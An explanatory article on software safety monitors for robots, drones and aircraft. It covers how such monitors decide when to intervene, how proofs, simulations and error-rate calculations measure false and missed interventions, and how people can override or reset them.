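# Software safety monitors in robots: how accurately they intervene and who can override them

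## What a safety monitor is and when an intervention counts as correct

A safety monitor is software that intervenes when it classifies a robot's or vehicle's state, or its next action, as unsafe. The primary controller is the person, program or learned model whose commands the monitor checks. The fallback is whatever takes over when the monitor intervenes, such as braking to a stop. Engineers have built such monitors for warehouse robots, robot arms, drones, cars, aircraft and spacecraft. Other names in the literature include run time assurance, enforcers and shields.

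Developers usually add a monitor because nobody can check the primary controller thoroughly enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a division of labour in which the primary controller pursues the task and the monitor enforces safety, in the same way whether the commands come from a pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. Developers can then verify a small, fixed piece of software instead of a large one that keeps changing. According to the tutorial, they still need some confidence in the primary controller. This leaves open how often the monitor intervenes when it should and who may overrule it.

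### The monitoring loop in a warehouse robot

A mobile robot is carrying a shelf down a warehouse aisle when a person steps out from between the racks. The robot's laser scanners measure the distance to nearby objects and people, and its navigation program, the primary controller in this example, computes a command to keep going at the present speed. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, the surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes. A sensible command can therefore be out of date before the wheels carry it out.

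The monitor makes its check before the robot travels any further. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes this check for the MiR250, a warehouse robot. The safety system selects a protective field, a zone around the robot, according to the robot's speed and state. If the scanners detect an unexpected object inside the field, the robot goes into a protective stop, which is the fallback. Once the field has stayed clear for two seconds, the navigation program automatically resumes control and the robot drives on.

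The field has to depend on the robot's speed. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, sensing and computing take 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. It covers 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking, so the monitor must intervene while the person is still at least 1.05 metres away. At half the speed, 0.34 metres is enough. A robot closer to a person than the distance its speed requires has left its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid harm, even if it has not hit anyone yet.

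The MiR250's monitor reads speed and scanner data but not the planned route. Other monitors inspect every command. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno built one for a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The monitor let a movement command pass only if it kept the drone inside the fence and left it where some later command could still keep it inside, given how far the drone drifts before it can turn. Otherwise, the monitor substituted a safe command, such as hovering.

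Designers disagree about what should trigger a monitor. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) compares warning systems for aircraft landing side by side that follow three different rules. One system raises an alert when an aircraft strays from its approach path into forbidden airspace. Another does so when it predicts a near collision. A third does so only when the probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre reaches 0.001. MiR's protective field is closest to the third rule, because it depends on whether the robot can still stop in time. When the primary controller uses a neural network to interpret camera images, the monitor may check the images instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether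 they look for conditions outside the intended use, inputs unlike the training data, or signs that the network is about to err. Any of these can be present without an accident following, so it is hard to define a correct intervention.

### Stopping, switching or modifying, and when control returns

The warehouse robot's monitor stops the machine, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its monitor has to switch to another controller. When a fighter aircraft is about to crash into terrain, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as it can. In Hobbs and colleagues' formulation, the primary controller sends a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>, and the filter finds the closest input that keeps the machine in its safe set. A robot arm reaching too near a person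 would then swerve slightly and carry on with its task.

A monitor that switches between two controllers can flip back and forth near the boundary, which wears out actuators and feels abrupt to passengers. A filter avoids this but needs more computation and a usable mathematical model of the machine. Its interventions are also harder to count, because it may change hundreds of commands by imperceptible amounts. Hobbs and colleagues therefore suggest recording how large the changes are as well as how long the monitor is active.

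When the monitor returns control is a separate design choice. An unlatched intervention ends as soon as the condition that triggered it clears, while a latched one continues until a stated release condition is met, such as the end of a manoeuvre, a set time or a person pressing a button. The MiR250's protective stop is technically latched, though only briefly, because of its two-second wait. After an emergency stop, the same robot stays stopped until someone presses the Resume button, according to MiR's user guide. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

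Latching matters to accuracy because it determines how much a mistake disrupts work. If the monitor takes a dangling strip of plastic for a person, a stop that releases automatically may delay the warehouse by a few seconds, while a latched stop requires somebody to walk to the robot to restart it. But automatic release risks restarting the robot when a person has only moved out of the scanner's view. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, therefore regulates automatic restart, and its zone table has a column for whether it is allowed, according to a white paper by the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021).

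### Four outcomes and two complications

Whether an intervention was correct depends on what would have happened without it. Crossing that with what the monitor did gives four outcomes.

| | The original action would have caused harm | The original action would have caused no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor intervenes | Correct intervention | False intervention |
| The monitor does not intervene | Missed intervention | Correct silence |

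A missed intervention and a false one rarely do equal harm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a lift with a fighter aircraft. Lift doors that fail to detect a person can crush someone, whereas doors that reopen for no reason at worst make people take the stairs, so designers accept many false interventions to avoid a missed one. A fighter that pulls up without cause interrupts its mission, so the acceptable rate of false interventions is very low. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both these rates and how rare the hazard is.

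An intervention can fall in the "correct" cell and still fail because it comes too late. In the warehouse example, suppose the monitor reacts when the person is 0.75 metres away instead of 1.05. The robot then has 0.45 metres left for braking and hits the person at about 0.95 metres per second. This intervention would count as a success in a tally of alarms, because the monitor detected a real danger and reduced the impact, but not in a tally of injuries. Winder and Kuchar take the stricter view and count any encounter with the hazard as a hazard event, whether the alert was absent, late or itself the cause.

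A monitor can also intervene late because its own check takes too long. The monitor on de Niza and colleagues' drone checked commands with a general-purpose logic solver, and they could never guarantee a maximum time for the solver to finish. They added a small program that issued a default hover command just before each deadline. When the check overran, this program took effect and kept the drone inside the fence.

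An intervention can also cause harm itself. Winder and Kuchar note that a false alarm can lead to an accident, since an unnecessary evasive turn may fly the aircraft into terrain. They conclude that designers must count such crashes as part of the hazard, even when the system is meant to prevent a different kind. For the warehouse robot, the stop itself may be unsafe, because MiR promises that the robot will halt within its protective field only if the load's weight, balance and friction are within specification. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements with this danger in mind, putting "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

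A monitor's score can depend heavily on what counts as a correct intervention. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) used 420 aerial images, most of them artificially degraded, to test a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for drones. When scored on whether it rejected unsafe sites, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805, where 1 would be perfect. The gain was only 0.108 when the scoring compared the safety of the drone's final landing place with and without the monitor. When the monitor rejects a good site, there may be no other, and the drone then opens a parachute wherever it is.

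### The counterfactual problem

If the warehouse robot stops and the person walks on unhurt, the stop may have prevented an injury, or it may have been unnecessary because the person had seen the robot and would have stepped aside. Winder and Kuchar point out that once an alert changes what happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A missed intervention leaves an injured person or a damaged machine, but a correct intervention and a false one may leave identical entries in the log.

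Published reliability figures measure how often safety equipment fails, not how often working equipment stops a robot for a harmless object. For example, MiR gives the function that selects the protective field a probability of dangerous failure of 4.01 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, or roughly one failure in 2.5 million hours.

Simulation offers the most direct remedy, because a simulator can run the same scene twice. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running each scenario with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions. Guerin and colleagues turn the comparison into three measures, each averaged over many situations. Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it. Residual hazard is the additional safety that perfect perception would have provided. Availability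 cost is the progress on the task lost because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so a designer can see what share of that hazard the monitor removes.

The measures were applied to a simulated car with a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles, in 53 runs with smoke, sun glare, image noise and other disturbances. The monitor seemed good when judged by the detection errors it caught, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it cut the car's driving time by 80 per cent while preventing half of the collisions. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, in which any emergency stop ended the run, as a latched stop with no release would. One early false intervention therefore lost all the driving time left in the run.

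A finer version of the method restores a single moment instead of a whole scene. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to vision-language-action models, which learn to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. The study saved the complete state of the simulator and model at intervals, then repeatedly ran the simulation forward from each saved state under different responses. In one case, a robot drops a block where it can hardly reach it. If left alone, the robot keeps trying until time runs out, whereas a reset lets it finish the task sooner. The bad outcome here is an unfinished task rather than an injury, and the simulator leaves out the damage and delays of real hardware.

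Outside simulation, investigators often rely on human judgement. The Auto GCAS developers defined an acceptable recovery as one that begins after an alert pilot would have pulled up. A 1995 study located that point by having pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting criterion, an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment for recovery. The criterion can be applied to every activation, but it measures agreement with pilots, not whether the aircraft would have crashed.

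Such agreement is not guaranteed. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, ran four driving-simulator studies and found that drivers judge whether they needed help by how dangerous the situation felt in retrospect. They also consider the manoeuvre they were planning, whereas a conventional collision warning is based on the time left before impact and does not take that plan into account. A driver about to change lanes may therefore see a technically justified warning as a mistake. Winder and Kuchar call this a perceived incorrect alert and distinguish it from a false alarm, which is sensible because people override a system when they perceive it to be wrong.

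### Ways to override a monitor

An override is an act by a person or another system that cancels, blocks or reverses an intervention, or switches the monitor off. The acts differ in how much protection they remove and for how long:

- Interrupting a manoeuvre ends one intervention already under way. Auto GCAS must allow the pilot to do this.
- Forcing a command through makes the machine carry out an action that the monitor would block, for instance driving on with an object still in the protective field.
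- Lowering the sensitivity leaves the monitor running with thinner margins. Auto GCAS has a "norm" mode and a "min" mode, the latter for low-level flying with fewer needless recoveries and less protection.
- Switching the monitor off removes all its interventions until somebody switches it on again.
- Resetting after a stop releases a latched intervention. If the monitor resumes its checks at once, a person who resets too early gets another stop. If the reset also suspends the checks, it amounts to forcing a command through.

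A monitor's accuracy and the use of these powers affect each other. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Yet the off switch also helped win pilots' trust. Machines can hold the same powers. Auto GCAS must not intervene when a program that checks the aircraft's subsystems reports a failure, whatever the terrain ahead.

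Claims that "a human can always override the robot" tend to merge the power to stop the robot with the power to keep it moving when the monitor would stop it. On the MiR250, anyone within reach can press a manual stop button, and the robot then waits for someone to press the separate Resume button, as another guide from MiR explains. This gives the robot one more reason to stop besides those the monitor already has, and a mistaken press usually only causes a delay. Overriding the monitor to keep the robot moving is more dangerous, because one person's mistake can remove the protection of everybody nearby. A robot may therefore let any passer-by stop it but let nobody override the monitor in this way. Aircraft can't halt in flight, so there a pilot overrides the monitor by interrupting a recovery, while starting one by hand adds to the monitor's protection.

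No single kind of evidence covers both how accurately monitors intervene and how people override them. Mathematical proofs can cover every state in a model of the machine, provided that the model and the sensors are right. Probability calculations show what error rates imply when real danger is rare. Simulations can show what would have happened if the monitor had acted differently, and trials on robots test whether the results hold with real sensors and brakes. Experiments and surveys show when people overrule a monitor, though often under artificial stakes. Service records from aircraft and cars cover real danger on a large scale, but seldom show what would have happened otherwise. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail but provide little evidence of how common they are. Standards and laws specify what a manufacturer must test and which powers a person must have,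 but do not measure how well either works.

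## What mathematical proofs guarantee about an intervention

A typical theorem about a safety monitor guarantees that a robot will never break a given rule, provided that it starts in a certain set of states, every command passes through the monitor, and the robot behaves as its equations predict. This rules out missed interventions but does not limit unnecessary ones. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) note in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that a monitor that always selects the fallback is safe and easy to design, but may keep the robot from ever doing its job. Most of the mathematical work therefore goes into letting the monitor wait longer before it intervenes.

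### From permitted states to safe states

Suppose a loaded warehouse robot is *d* metres from a fixed obstacle and driving straight towards it at *v* metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². The rule is that *d* must not fall below zero, and the states that obey it form the constraint set. A monitor cannot prevent collisions just by checking that the robot is in this set, because the set includes a robot that is 10 centimetres from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, and such a robot cannot stop in time.

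A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from speed *v* needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so it can stop before an obstacle *d* metres away only if *d* is at least that large. Control engineers express this condition as a function, here *h* = 2*d* − *v*², and call the states where *h* is zero or more the safe set. At 2 metres, the highest safe speed is 2 m/s. When *h* is negative in this example, −*h* is the square of the speed at which the robot hits the obstacle despite full braking. At 2 metres and 2.2 m/s, *h* is −0.84 and the impact speed is about 0.92 m/s.

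A set is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set always stays in it. To prove this for the robot, let *a* be its acceleration, negative when it brakes. Then *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *a*), which is zero under full braking, where *a* = −1. A robot that brakes fully from a state with *h* ≥ 0 therefore keeps the same *h* until it stops, and it never passes the obstacle. For more complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem, which lets them prove invariance without computing the machine's future motion. They only need to check that *h* is not falling at the boundary of the set, where *h* = 0.

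Whether a set of states is invariant depends on both the robot and its controller. If the fallback may brake at only 0.5 m/s² because harder braking would topple the robot's load, the highest safe speed at 2 metres drops from 2 to about 1.41 m/s. The viability kernel is the largest set that any permissible controller could keep invariant. For the robot with full brakes, the kernel is exactly the set where *h* ≥ 0. A monitor that used the exact kernel, with a perfect model and perfect sensors, would block exactly those commands that made a collision unavoidable, so it would have no missed or false interventions. Real monitors have to use a smaller set, and they intervene falsely when they block commands that would take the robot outside that set but keep it within the kernel.

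### How safety margins create false interventions

Part of the difference is deliberate. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to sense, compute and apply its brakes, it travels 0.2*v* metres before it starts to slow down, and the highest safe speed at 2 metres falls to about 1.81 m/s. If the measured distance may also be wrong by 0.3 metres, the monitor has to calculate the limit from 1.7 metres, which lowers it to about 1.65 m/s.

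At 1.7 m/s, the robot travels 0.34 metres during the delay and 1.45 metres while braking, or 1.79 metres in all. If the measured distance is 2 metres and the measurement is exact, the robot has 0.21 metres to spare. The monitor's intervention is then false, because a navigation program that was going to brake a tenth of a second later would also have stopped in time. But if the true distance is 1.7 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.4 m/s even when it brakes at once. The monitor receives the same reading in both cases, so it can avoid the collision only by also intervening falsely when the measurement is exact.

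Engineers can build such margins into the proof itself. The model then contains a range of possible disturbances instead of a single prediction, and the condition on *h* must hold for all of them. For example, if the brakes may deliver anything between 0.8 and 1 m/s², the limit is calculated with 0.8 m/s², and the highest safe speed at 2 metres is 1.79 m/s before any allowance for delay. The guarantee holds only for disturbances within the assumed range, and a wider range leads to more unnecessary interventions.

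The rest of the difference comes from the mathematics. For machines with many joints or complicated motion, the viability kernel may be impossible to calculate. Engineers then use a smaller set that they can prove invariant, often an ellipsoid around a state of rest. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such sets may be far smaller than the largest possible one. However good its sensors are, a monitor built on such a set intervenes in states from which the machine could easily have recovered.

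### Switching to a fallback

The simplest way to enforce a safe set is the Simplex architecture, which has an unverified primary controller, a verified fallback, and a small piece of logic that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) describes this logic as a monitor that predicts the machine's state one time step ahead under the primary controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, it applies the fallback.

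With a step of 0.1 seconds, a robot at 2 metres that is commanded to hold its speed of 1.5 m/s would be at 1.85 metres one step later. There *h* is 1.45, so the command passes. At 1.95 m/s, the same command would take the robot to 1.805 metres, where *h* is −0.19, so the monitor brakes instead. The proof that the robot stays in the safe set covers both cases. A command that passes leads to a safe state by definition, and the safe set is invariant under the fallback.

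The fallback must take over when *h* is small, but the switching formula in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial has the inequality backwards. It applies the fallback when *h* is greater than or equal to a small positive margin. With a margin of 0.5, a robot following this formula at 1 m/s would brake with 10 metres of free floor ahead (*h* = 19) and drive on with 0.6 metres left (*h* = 0.2). A proof of the intended rule would not apply to a robot programmed with the printed formula. The tutorial's explanatory text and step-by-step algorithms give the correct logic, as does Ravaioli and colleagues' formula.

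A fallback controller that eventually returns a robot to normal operation may still be unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) distinguish stability from safety using a parcel robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement about 2 metres wide. A stable fallback returns the robot to the path, but the robot may leave the pavement on the way. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while it can still recover the robot without letting it stray more than 1 metre from the path. Jäger and colleagues also keep the fallback in control for a minimum period, the dwell time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each is stable on its own.

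This rapid switching, or chatter, can also occur in the braking example. If the brakes are slightly stronger than modeled, full braking makes *h* rise. The monitor then returns control, the navigation program speeds up again, and the monitor brakes a moment later. A dwell time (a minimum time before the monitor returns control) or a separate, stricter threshold for returning control prevents this but makes interventions longer.

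### Simulating the escape before allowing the next move

When no formula for the safe set is available, the monitor can test one state at a time. It computes where the proposed command would take the machine in the next step, simulates the fallback from there, and allows the command only if the simulated machine obeys the rule all the way to a state known to be safe. Auto GCAS simulates its pull-up this way. The safe state at the end can be standing still for a ground robot, but an aircraft needs something like a safe circle to fly, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit.

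If the robot is again 2 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.5 m/s, a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds would leave it 1.845 metres away and moving at 1.6 m/s. Full braking would then take 1.28 metres, leaving 0.565 metres to spare, so the monitor allows the command. This calculation gives the same answer as the formula for *h*, but it would also work for a machine with no known formula of that kind.

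When a monitor checks safety by simulating the fallback, developers can account for a heavier load by changing only the braking figure in the simulation, without recalculating the whole set of safe states. The program that proposes the fallback doesn't have to be reliable. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that check each escape route proposed by an unverified program, such as a neural network, and store the last one that passed. If the program later fails to find a new escape route, the machine follows the stored one.

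The prediction is the weak point. Small errors in the model or the starting state may grow as the simulated escape gets longer, so the machine requires a wider margin or a larger set of safe end states, so that it can reach one sooner. The simulation also checks only separate moments, and in principle the machine could break the rule between two of them. Shorter steps or a slightly stricter rule deal with this problem.

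### Correcting the command with a barrier function

A control barrier function gives a safety filter its condition for changing a command: *h* must never fall faster than a rate proportional to *h* itself. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. With a gain γ, the condition for the braking robot is

−2*v*(1 + *a*) + γ*h* ≥ 0, or equivalently *a* ≤ −1 + γ*h*/(2*v*).

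At 2 metres and 1.5 m/s, *h* is 1.75. With a gain of 1 per second, the robot must already brake at about 0.42 m/s² or harder. In the same state, a switch with no added margins would not intervene yet. If the robot held its speed, the switch would apply full braking 0.58 seconds later, with 1.125 metres remaining.

Engineers call such filters minimally invasive, which is true only in the sense that they make the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. At 2 metres and 1.5 m/s, the filter can intervene even though no change is needed for safety. The gain, γ, determines how much earlier than necessary the filter acts. For a robot holding a constant speed *v*, the extra distance is *v*/γ, equivalent to adding 1/γ seconds of reaction time. At 1.5 m/s, a filter with a gain of 1 begins to act at about 2.63 metres, though its first corrections are tiny. With a gain of 5, it begins at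 about 1.43 metres and has to brake much harder.

For the robot, the function *h* includes *v*² because distance alone changes at the rate −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration. A filter that used only distance would have no condition to impose on the command. For more complicated machines, Ravaioli and colleagues build a sequence of conditions, each on the rate of change of the one before, until the command appears in one. Their software computes the derivatives automatically, because working them out by hand is tedious and error-prone.

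The guarantee also requires a permissible command in every state of the safe set. The braking robot always has one, since full braking satisfies the condition whenever *h* ≥ 0. When several rules apply at once, their conditions can contradict each other. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list this among their objections to filters, along with the risk that the optimisation fails or finishes late. The optimisation is comparatively easy when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does here. Otherwise, it may be hard to guarantee a maximum computing time.

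Researchers disagree about whether a filter avoids chatter. Hobbs and colleagues expect it to, because its output varies smoothly with the state. According to Jäger and colleagues' 2026 review of competing methods, small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the filter's constraint on and off, which makes the commands jump. The braking example suggests that either can happen, depending on the gain and the sensor noise. With a high gain, the filter waits until the last moment and then behaves much like a switch. At 1.5 m/s, a jump of 5 centimetres in the measured distance shifts the permitted acceleration by 0.03 m/s² when the gain is 1, but by 0.67 m/s² when it is 20.

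| Method | Response at 2 m when the robot holds 1.5 m/s | Preparation | Computation at each step | Behaviour near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a precomputed safe set | None for another 0.58 s | A formula or stored map of the safe set, and a fallback | One short prediction and a look-up | Full braking, with chatter unless control returns late |
| Switch with a simulated escape | None for another 0.58 s | A fallback and some safe end states | A simulation of the whole escape | The same |
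| Barrier-function filter, gain 1 per second | Braking of 0.42 m/s² | A suitable function *h* | A small optimisation | Gradual braking, with chatter possible at high gain |

A filter can also use simulated escapes instead of a formula for *h*, but it then needs a fallback and much more computation. Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and filters, each with a formula and with simulated escapes, in a simulation that started 1.75 metres from the obstacle with a primary controller that always demanded full acceleration. The two switches behaved almost identically, as did the two filters, which were slightly more conservative. Having a formula for the boundary therefore made little difference to when the monitor intervened, at least for a machine this simple.

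Blending also avoids abrupt switching. The monitor mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight near the boundary. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average steers the robot straight into it. Jäger and colleagues cite this kind of cancellation as one reason blended control is hard to certify.

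### Reachability and learned controllers

Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach, given bounded errors in its sensors, its model and its surroundings, whereas simulating one escape tests only one possible future. Musau and colleagues used reachability analysis on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor computed all the positions the car could reach within the next second and switched to the fallback if any of them overlapped an obstacle or the predicted path of another car. It had 25 milliseconds for each calculation. The researchers based the one-second horizon on measurements of the car's stopping time at speeds below 1.5 m/s.

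This proof covers the detection of danger but not the fallback program, which steered towards the widest gap. Musau and colleagues deliberately did not verify that program. Their predictions also relied on other cars keeping their speed and direction for the next second.

Before connecting the fallback, the researchers ran several primary controllers while the monitor only labelled their actions safe or unsafe. The controller that followed the centre line of the track generally had the highest share of actions labelled safe, but it also had the most collisions because it did not steer around obstacles. The gap-following controller often drove close to walls and other cars, so relatively few of its actions were labelled safe, yet it had the lowest collision rate. The share of actions labelled unsafe is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a controller is. A monitor can correctly detect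 that a collision is possible and still interrupt a good controller far more often than necessary.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the largest safe set, meaning all the states from which a controller can keep the machine safe over time. It treats control as a game against an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbance. Without disturbances, the braking robot's safe set would again be *h* ≥ 0. For machines with more variables, the usual method calculates the set on a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion, so engineers usually compute the set in advance, using simplified models.

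When the primary controller is a learned program, researchers often call the monitor a shield. The proofs above apply to it unchanged. A shield can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as never entering a loading bay before the gate has opened. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, the shield can block dangerous actions during training as well. Subtracting points for unsafe behaviour instead would discourage it but not guarantee that the program avoids it. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to include a shield in training as an open research question.

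### Switching later without losing the guarantee

Jäger and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false interventions by enlarging the provably safe set. Their parcel robot again had to stay within 1 metre of its path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on the curve ahead, so a single safe set valid for every curve has to be small. They therefore calculated a separate set for each range of curvature in advance. As the robot drives, the monitor combines only the sets for the curves just ahead. They also gave the monitor two fallbacks, one of which recovers more slowly than the other but from larger deviations.

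Simulations tested the method using the same equations as the proof, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. In every run, the primary controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. Having both fallbacks available gave the primary controller slightly more freedom: the monitor switched at an average deviation of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one fallback was available.

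The guarantee failed on the physical robot. With the same one-step prediction, every set-up broke the 1-metre limit, with largest deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The equations assumed that the robot reached each commanded speed and turning rate instantly, and they left out wheel slip and motor delays. The researchers then extended the prediction. Ten steps (0.5 seconds) still led to three violations in 129 interventions. Only 15 steps (0.75 seconds) prevented violations, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres across 70 interventions. If the interventions are treated as independent trials, 70 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4 per cent. The 15-step horizon was found by experiment and is not part of the proof. It also reduces some of the freedom gained from the larger safe sets.

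The researchers then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban test track. They used 12 steps, although only the 15-step setting had held throughout the earlier tests. In three runs, the monitor intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attributed to breaks in the planned path. The test shows that the monitor can work with a learned driver, but it does not provide a rate of false interventions.

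The monitor used little of the 50 milliseconds available in each step, averaging 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions and taking 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Most of the computation was done beforehand and took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each candidate fallback. Jäger and colleagues point out that the gap between the average and the worst case needs further analysis before anyone can guarantee the timing.

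### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The parcel robot's proof was correct, but the robot did not match its model. Every proof in this field has this weakness, and other assumptions can also fail, such as those about the actuators. Suppose the warehouse robot is 2 metres from the obstacle and moving at exactly 2 m/s. If its brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 0.63 m/s, even though the monitor intervened exactly when the theorem required.

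Errors in state estimates can cause a monitor to miss a necessary intervention or make a false one. The parcel robot estimated the curvature of its path by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints gave a smooth estimate but could hide a sharp bend, which might lead to a missed intervention, while using few meant that noise could trigger false ones. In one physical test, the monitor briefly took over because the navigation software had replanned the path and the estimated curvature jumped. The proof for the safe set takes the curvature as given, so this jump did not invalidate it.

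The rule itself must also be correct. The function *h* = 2*d* − *v*² is right for a fixed obstacle. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, and the robot is 2 metres away and moving at 1.5 m/s, *h* is still 1.75, well above zero. Yet even if the robot brakes fully at once, the two meet after one second, with the robot still moving at 0.5 m/s. Checking the equations would not reveal this mistake, because they are correct for an obstacle that stays still.

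Developers can make such assumptions explicit by verifying each component against a contract. For example, the contracts could require the distance sensor's error to be no more than 0.3 metres and the brakes to reach a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² within 0.2 seconds. The monitor's proof then assumes that the components meet these requirements. The contracts make clear which measurement or test has to support each assumption, but someone still has to carry it out.

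Two monitors may conflict even if each is proven safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One existing design deals with the more critical danger first, so the aircraft may leave its airspace while it avoids the ground. To prove that both rules hold together, developers would have to find an escape that satisfies both, which takes more time and money.

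Finally, the guarantee holds only if the monitor's output reaches the motors. In the braking example, pressing a stop button preserves the guarantee because full braking never lowers *h*, but forcing the robot to drive on can break it quickly. If the robot is 2 metres away at 2 m/s and somebody overrides the monitor for a quarter of a second, keeping the speed constant, *h* falls to −1. Even if the monitor then regains control and brakes fully, the robot hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. A barrier-function filter with a gain of 1 would require braking of 1.25 m/s² at that point, which is more than the brakes can deliver, so no permissible command would exist. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback even for filters, to take over when the optimisation has no solution.

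## What probability calculations say about false and missed alarms

If a monitor's sensors or learned components can make mistakes, it cannot guarantee correct alarms, and its accuracy has to be described by error rates. When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even if those rates are low. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 in 10,000 of the checks a warehouse robot's monitor makes, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of checks with a hazard and 0.1 per cent of checks without one. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are true.

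Better detection would hardly raise the share of true alarms, which would still be about 9 per cent if the monitor caught all 100 hazards. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent per check would raise it to about half. The share also depends on how common hazards are where the robot works. If engineers keep stepping in front of the robot during a test, so that half the checks are hazardous, 99.9 per cent of the monitor's alarms are true. In the warehouse, staff see ten false stops from the same monitor for every justified one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the break-even false-alarm rate, at which the losses from needless stops equal the harm prevented.

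A monitor that runs ten checks per second makes 300 checks in a 30-second task. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per check and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 26 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require a rate of only one false alarm in about 30,000 checks.

Errors in successive checks are rarely independent, because one camera image looks much like the next. The same rate of 0.1 per cent per check could mean false alarms in as few as 0.1 per cent of tasks, if the alarms are concentrated in those tasks, or in as many as 30 per cent, if no task has more than one. Developers therefore need to measure the share of tasks with false alarms directly.

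### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Monitors for learned robots often compute a score that rises as the robot's behaviour becomes more unusual. Conformal calibration is a way to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it on four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle, two of them in simulation and two on a real robot. Their score measured how poorly each new camera image fitted the preceding images and commands, according to a model trained on successful demonstrations. For each task, the procedure was as follows:

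1. Collect *N* successful runs of the robot, here 19.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Choose α, the tolerated share of successful runs with a false alarm, here 5 per cent.
4. Sort the peaks from lowest to highest and take number (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the highest peak.
5. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds this value.

The reasoning behind step 4 starts with a new successful run, which brings the number of peaks to 20. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new run's peak is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, chance of being the highest. This probability applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains, because each run contributes only its peak.

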